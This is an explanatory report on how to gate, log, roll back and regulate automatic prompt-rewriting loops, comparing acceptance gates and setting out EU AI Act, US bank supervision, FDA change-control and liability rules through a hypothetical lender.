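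$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{accepted changes that do unacceptable harm}}{\text{all accepted changes}}\right]$$

The experiment compared five gates on questions about documents, reading comprehension and programming, with two recent models and 900 rounds per gate. The loop could edit the whole harness. The table shows averages over the six combinations of task and model.

| Gate | Gain in points | Accepted changes that did not help | Real improvements accepted |
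|---|---|---|---|
| Keep any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14% |
| SGM-H | 2.8 | 0% | 1% |
| SGM-B | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |

The two SGM gates are designed to avoid even one false acceptance in a whole run. They accepted only three changes between them, so they were safe mainly because almost nothing changed. TRUST finished only 1.2 points above the simple rule and did worse than it in two of the six combinations. This fits Hu and Tang's finding that stricter tests did not improve whole runs. TRUST's main benefit is that it puts far fewer bad changes into use during a run.

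TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. With the settings in this experiment, the guarantee is that, on average, at most 30% of accepted changes lower the score by ten points or more. It also depends on a correction for reused test cases, and Gao, Qi and Cui have no method for working out how large that correction should be.

None of these gates can detect harm on requests that the tests leave out.

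### Small losses that add up

A gate that compares each version only with the one before it can let quality decline slowly. *HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a loop that revised a customer-service agent's harness. The gate was meant to reject any edit that broke a task the agent had already solved. Over five rounds the loop added five reminders to the instructions, and each one passed. Compliance with the service rules rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as the newer reminders began to conflict with older ones. A sixth reminder also passed, and compliance fell to 80.7%.

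A model reviewing the edits had identified the previous five as being of the same kind, but it approved the sixth because the earlier ones had worked as predicted. Two rounds later, the loop replaced the accumulated reminders with a different design, and compliance recovered.

The gate missed the decline partly because the agent had two attempts at each task and one success was enough. If the agent's chance of success on a single attempt is *p*, the task counts as solved with probability:

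$$1-(1-p)^2$$

Suppose five edits each lower *p* by five points, taking it from 95% to 70%. The chance that the task counts as solved falls only from 99.8% to 91%, and no single edit lowers it by more than three points. The agent has become much less reliable, but the gate will usually record no change.

A tolerance for small losses creates the same problem. Under Akhtyamov's rule, 20 changes could each break a different 0.5% of the correct cases, for a total of nearly 10%. Once a change breaks a case, the case is no longer in *C*, so the rule doesn't require later versions to repair it. Akhtyamov's simulation couldn't reveal this, because the gate never admitted more than four changes in a run.

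A test for cumulative damage therefore needs a fixed point of comparison, such as the last version that a person examined closely. Let *C*₀ be the cases which that version answered correctly. However many changes have passed since, the newest version must satisfy:

$$\frac{\text{number of cases in } C_0 \text{ that the newest version gets wrong}}{\text{number of cases in } C_0}\le \varepsilon_{\text{total}}$$

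The limit ε_total applies to all the changes together. The test should run each task many more times than twice, so that it can detect a fall from 95% to 70%. To keep the cost down, it can run after every few changes instead of every one. Someone has to update the labels and the reference version when the business's rules change.

Another useful measure is the largest fall from an earlier peak. Gao, Qi and Cui found that this fall averaged 5.0 points for the rule that keeps any higher score and 0.05 for TRUST. In the customer-service example, it was 19.3 points. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) describes a gate that rejects a change if results worsen by more than a set amount on any recent batch of tasks. That should catch a quick decline, but a slow one could continue as older batches drop out of the comparison.

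Dividing tasks among several versions of the harness can also help. On a varied set of 103 research tasks, Chen, Lu and colleagues' loop peaked at 73.8% in round four and fell to 49.5% by round 15. When the loop kept several versions and sent each task to the one that had done best on similar tasks, it finished at 87.4% with no decline. The scores come from the tasks the loop learned from, so performance on new tasks could be lower.

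Changes can interact outside experiments too. Anthropic reported that the length limit it added to Claude Code hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Testing the new line alone could miss such an effect, so the gate should test the complete prompt that users will get.

### Records, gradual release and rollback

When quality falls after a dozen changes, a company without records may have to test them one at a time to find the cause. Before any change takes effect, Akhtyamov's system records the test result and a digital fingerprint of the versions before and after. Each record also contains the fingerprint of the previous record, so if anyone removes or reorders one, the fingerprints no longer match.

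Such a record shows which instructions were in use, but not how the system behaved. The prompt can stay the same while the provider updates the model or a tool starts returning different data. Akhtyamov recommends keeping the model version fixed where possible, storing the tools' responses, and regularly running a fixed set of prompts to detect changes.

Records are more useful if they include a prediction. In Chen, Lu and colleagues' system, every edit comes with a list of the tasks it is expected to improve or harm. In a simulated household, the share of predicted changes that came true fell from 80% to zero over four rounds, a sign that rewording had stopped helping. The same measure did not flag the customer-service reminders.

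Gradual release addresses faults that appear only with real users. Suppose a prompt causes a serious error on one request in 1,000, and the company handles 100,000 requests a day. Releasing the prompt to 1% of users would cause about one such error a day instead of 100. But the first day has a 37% chance of passing without an error, so a short trial can easily miss the fault.

According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic plans to observe changes for a period before releasing them more widely and to test every system prompt change separately for each model. It also wants more staff to use the exact version that customers get, because internal testers had been using different versions.

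*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) points out that a released change can alter the requests that follow, so live results need careful interpretation. If the furniture shop's new prompt made the model ask customers more questions, the next week's emails would include more replies, and comparing that week with the previous one would be misleading. Randomly assigning customers to the old or new prompt during the same week reduces this problem.

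Rollback limits how long a bad change lasts. *PACE* (2026), a paper separate from ZayxShawn's gate of the same name, describes a loop in which one edit raised validation accuracy from 80.9% to 83.5%. The next three edits scored between 77.4% and 79.1%, and the loop restored the better version each time.

Restoring an earlier prompt doesn't undo what the system did while the bad version was in use. If the furniture shop's agent misfiled emails for a week and those emails later became reference answers, the next search could produce a prompt that repeats the mistake. In their survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues found little evidence on how to repair this kind of damage, or on whether a fault returns once the system resumes changing itself.

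### What do people still decide?

In all these designs, people still choose the score, the tests and the limits on edits. They also have to notice when the reference answers are out of date.

People decide who can stop the loop and when a change needs a person's approval. The system by Chen, Lu and colleagues can ask for human approval of risky edits, but they did not use this option in their experiments. Akhtyamov left human approval out of the simulation. So neither study shows how well a gate and a human reviewer work together.

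Someone also has to decide how much harm is acceptable, which statistics can't settle. Akhtyamov's limit of 0.5% allowed a change to break up to 33 of the 6,696 correct cases, and the rule counts every broken case equally. Those 33 could all be false alarms, which take up some of an analyst's time, or designated owners whom the lender now clears. A lender that considers the second outcome much worse needs a separate, stricter limit for missed flags.

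## What do laws and supervisors require when prompts change automatically?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor US bank guidance requires a person to approve every rewritten prompt. Under the AI Act, a company can assess a range of changes in advance, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves such ranges for medical devices. Changes outside the range may need a new assessment. US bank supervisors have no binding rules specific to automatic prompt rewriting, but ordinary lending law still applies.

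As an example of how these rules work, suppose a lender operating in the EU uses another company's language model to sort personal loan applications into accept, refuse, or refer to staff. The lender built the rest of the system itself. Every Sunday, a loop rewrites the prompt and scores the candidates on past loans, using records of whether customers repaid. On Monday, it puts the highest-scoring prompt into use without anyone reading it first.

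### When does a new prompt need a new assessment?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its most detailed duties for high-risk systems. As Akhtyamov notes, these include systems that evaluate whether individuals are creditworthy. Under the Act, the lender is both the provider, because it develops the system and puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, because it uses the system.

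Before using the system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data, logging and human oversight. For credit screening, the provider does this without an outside inspector.

A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If the lender's assessment never mentioned the loop, a rewrite that only tidied the grammar would not be substantial, but one that made the system less accurate for some applicants could be. The lender would therefore have to check each Monday's rewrite to determine whether it was substantial.

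Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The description must also cover the technical measures that keep the system compliant. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended other parts of the Act but left both of these provisions unchanged.

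### Does a prompt-rewriting loop "continue to learn"?

The Act does not define the phrase. The best argument for including prompt loops comes from recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That description fits the lender's loop well, and the recital does not mention weights. A changed decision also affects an applicant the same way whether new weights or new text caused it.

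The opposite argument is that the language model learns nothing, since its weights stay fixed. Article 3 defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", which suggests the drafters had numerical training in mind. Recital 12 refers to "self-learning capabilities" that let a system change while in use, but the lender's loop is a separate program that runs on stored cases and then installs a new version, much like an ordinary software update. This argument is weaker for agents that add lessons to their own prompts after each request.

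The broader reading seems better, because recital 128 describes what the system does, not how it stores what it has learned. But recitals are not binding on their own, and courts have not had to decide the question because the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

Whether a system counts as continuing to learn matters less than one might expect, because Article 3(23) already excludes changes the provider planned for in the initial assessment from the definition of a substantial modification. For systems that do continue to learn, Article 43(4) mainly gives the lender more certainty, and Article 15(4) requires providers to reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs.

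The lender has this problem because it finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If one week's prompt leads it to wrongly refuse most self-employed applicants, the data will gain few new loans to self-employed people, and later searches will have little evidence that those refusals were wrong.

Whether the loop counts as training could also affect which data the lender must check. Under the revised Article 10(6), the data quality rules cover only the testing data when a high-risk system does not use techniques that involve training a model. If prompt rewriting is not training, the examples the optimizer reads might fall outside those rules. A cautious lender would check them anyway, because the loop can turn errors in the examples into instructions.

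### Can a company fix free text in advance?

Akhtyamov argues that changes are "pre-determinable" when the set of permitted edits and the admission rule are fixed, because the provider can write both into the technical documentation before release. In Akhtyamov's simulation, the program chose from a short list of edits.

A language model writing free text has no such list. The lender can't describe every prompt its loop might produce, but it can specify which paragraphs the optimizer may edit, which subjects are off limits, and which tests a candidate must pass. Whether that is enough depends on whether the Act requires the provider to specify each change in advance or only to set limits on the changes.

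Article 43(4) covers changes to the system "and its performance", so the documentation should probably state the expected range of results as well as the permitted edits. A sentence such as "the prompt may improve over time" would hardly determine anything. The lender would have a much stronger case if the loop could edit only the instructions for reading payslips and bank statements, and if accuracy had to stay within a stated range for every group of applicants.

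Article 3(23) has no explicit rule for adding up small changes, so the documentation should also limit the total difference between a prompt and the version originally assessed.

Akhtyamov presents this reading of the Act as a design argument, not a compliance opinion, and no supervisor has reviewed it. The design also has no mechanism for detecting bias, because the simulated cases contain no protected characteristics such as sex or ethnic origin. A real lender would have to add one before relying on the design.

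### Logs, human oversight and monitoring

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help people identify a substantial modification. Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months and the technical documentation for ten years. These provisions do not mention prompt versions, but the lender's logs would be of little use without them. The loop can produce 52 prompts a year, so the prompt may have changed by the time an applicant refused in March asks for an explanation in June. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain high-risk decisions, and the lender could not properly explain the March refusal if it had kept only June's prompt.

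Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system in use be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its outputs and stop it. It doesn't require them to approve each new prompt, so the lender could assign trained staff to review refusals and let the loop choose the wording. But if the system's limits change every Monday, staff can't understand them without being told, so they would need at least a summary of what changed and which decisions it affected.

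The provider must also have a procedure for managing modifications (Article 17) and a system for monitoring performance after release (Article 72). The Omnibus slightly relaxed the monitoring duty. The Commission can no longer impose a standard monitoring plan and must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers must still maintain a monitoring system and a plan, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms.

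### When do the high-risk duties start?

The duties for credit screening start on 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Union postponed them in the Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. High-risk systems that form part of products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028.

A system already in use before the start date is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly after that date, in which case the provider has to comply in full.

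That could be a problem for a prompt that changes every week. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, which normally excludes changes foreseen in the initial assessment. But an exempt system may never have had an initial assessment, so its provider could not show that the changes were foreseen. The first rewrite after 2 December 2027 that affected compliance could therefore end the lender's exemption. It would be safer to assess the system and document the loop before then.

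### Could a new prompt make the lender a model provider?

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one the lender uses. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission explained when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model. This happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission compares the computing power used for training:

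$$C_{\text{modification}}>\tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

Both quantities are measured in arithmetic operations. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

Changing a prompt involves no training, so the left side is zero. The result would be the same in practice even if the Commission counted all the computation in the search. GEPA's six searches with GPT-4.1 Mini used an average of about 14.4 million tokens each. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ per search. At one search a week, the lender would need more than 220 years to reach the lower threshold.

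The compute figure is only an indication, so in theory a modification below it could still count. But a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, which every other customer continues to use, so it seems unlikely that a prompt alone could meet the test. If the lender later fine-tuned the model on the loop's best outputs, that training would count.

A different rule applies to the system built around the model. If the lender had bought a finished credit-screening product and its own loop then made a substantial modification to it, Article 25 would make the lender the provider, with all the provider's duties. The Omnibus specifies the help the original provider would then owe, including technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. A company that sells a tool for ordinary purposes can avoid this obligation by clearly stating that customers must not turn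 it into a high-risk system.

### What do US bank supervisors expect?

If the lender were a large American bank, much less guidance would address its loop. On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk (the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output). The Federal Reserve issued the new text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

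The guidance recommends validating a model before its first use and monitoring it afterwards. It also recommends critical review by experts who are independent enough to object and have the standing to get changes made. How often to validate depends partly on how often the model changes, so a prompt that is rewritten weekly seems to need frequent validation.

However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell therefore reads the footnote as leaving generative AI subject to the general expectations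 for risk management.

The boundary may be hard to apply. Suppose the language model only reads payslips and passes each applicant's income to a conventional scoring model, which makes the decision. The scoring model is still covered, and the guidance treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk. If a rewritten prompt causes the language model to count overtime as regular income, it changes the scoring model's inputs, even though the prompt itself is not covered.

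The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The regulators said they would ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, but on 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned.

On 4 November, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. It covers generative and agentic systems and lists credit decisions among their uses. Under the framework, controls may depend on the consequences of a failure rather than on how advanced the technology is. By that standard, the lender's loop deserves close attention even though each rewrite is a few lines of text.

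The OCC's framework creates no requirements for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Under the framework, a bank may document what a system is allowed to do and assess its risks before release and after any material change. Examiners may distinguish between a person who approves an output or action before it takes effect ("in the loop") and one who monitors the system and can step in ("on the loop"). Validation may be adapted to models that change continuously. The lender would still have to judge which of its weekly rewrites were material changes.

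A bank should also expect examiners to ask about its use of AI. Reuters reported in June that regulators had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

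The binding rules come from lending law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination and entitles applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal. A bank whose prompt changes weekly must give the reasons that applied under the version used for that decision, so it needs to keep a record of every prompt.

### How does the FDA approve changes in advance?

The FDA already approves some ranges of software changes before they happen. Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices two years later. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission. The plan can cover changes that software installs automatically.

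A plan has three parts. The table shows what each contains, with invented examples of what the lender could write if a similar system existed for credit.

| Part of the plan | What the FDA expects | What the lender could write |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Specific changes, how often they occur, and whether software or people make them | Once a week, the loop may automatically edit the instructions for reading payslips and bank statements |
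| Modification protocol | Data, retraining, tests with pass marks, and how updates reach users | Each prompt must pass on 2,000 past applications that the search has not used, with limits on errors for each group; release starts with 5% of applicants |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, how the protocol controls the risks, and the combined effect of all changes | Fewer misread documents; risk of new errors for people with irregular income; total change measured against the original prompt |

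A change can pass the tests and still fall outside the plan. In an example from a 2019 FDA discussion paper, a manufacturer planned to retrain intensive-care software to raise fewer false alarms. The plan covered a retrained version that did this. If the manufacturer then found that the software could also predict a patient's deterioration 15 minutes ahead and wanted to advertise this, it needed a further review because that was a new use.

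The ordinary rules apply to changes that are outside the plan or don't follow the protocol. For most devices, the manufacturer then needs a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it alters the intended use in a major way. Revising the plan usually requires a new submission too.

The FDA is stricter than the AI Act is on credit screening because it examines the plan before anyone relies on it. Under the AI Act, the lender would assess its own plan, and an authority might look at it only after a complaint. The FDA also expects each plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A loop that could rewrite the whole prompt would be hard to fit into such a plan.

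Three possible rewrites show how the regimes differ. The second could disadvantage parents who took time off to look after children.

| Rewrite | AI Act, once the duties apply | US bank supervision | Under an FDA-style plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer instructions for reading payslips, within the documented limits | Not substantial | Bank's own controls | No new submission |
| New rule that counts gaps in employment against applicants, outside the limits | Substantial if it affects compliance, for example by making errors more common for one group | Probably material; discrimination law applies | New submission if the effect could be significant |
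| Prompt also sets the interest rate | Probably a new purpose, so a new assessment | Bank may document and reassess the new use | Probably a new submission |

### Who answers for harm when nobody approved the change?

The company that runs the loop is usually legally responsible for it. The AI Act's duties fall on providers and deployers, whether a person or a program chose the prompt. For most of these duties, a breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But the Act does not itself give injured people a right to claim compensation.

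The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for some kinds of harm caused by defective products, including software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts are to take into account a product's ability to continue learning, and a manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose only in a later update under its control. A manufacturer whose loop wrote a dangerous prompt for a medical device would therefore gain little by arguing that nobody had read the prompt.

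This directive would not help an applicant whom the lender wrongly refused a loan. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or personal data files, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. The applicant would have to rely on discrimination law, data-protection law or national negligence law, and the result could differ between countries.

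In the United States, too, companies can be held responsible for what their automated systems do. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that it had failed to test its automated lending models for discriminatory effects. The settlement sets no precedent, but the allegation concerned missing tests and controls, not who had approved a particular version. Since January 2026, a California statute has also barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm.

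A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar excuse in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay. The case was a small claim about one answer, and the decision does not bind courts elsewhere.

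The law is less settled on how the companies involved should share the loss. The lender might blame the supplier of the loop for a faulty gate, or the model's provider for an update that changed how a previously safe prompt behaved. Their contracts will often decide who bears the loss. In a negligence case, a court would probably ask what a careful company would have done, and the lack of a human reviewer could count against the lender. The lender's best defence would be a record showing that it tested the prompt on cases like the claimant's, released it gradually and withdrew it as soon as the errors appeared.
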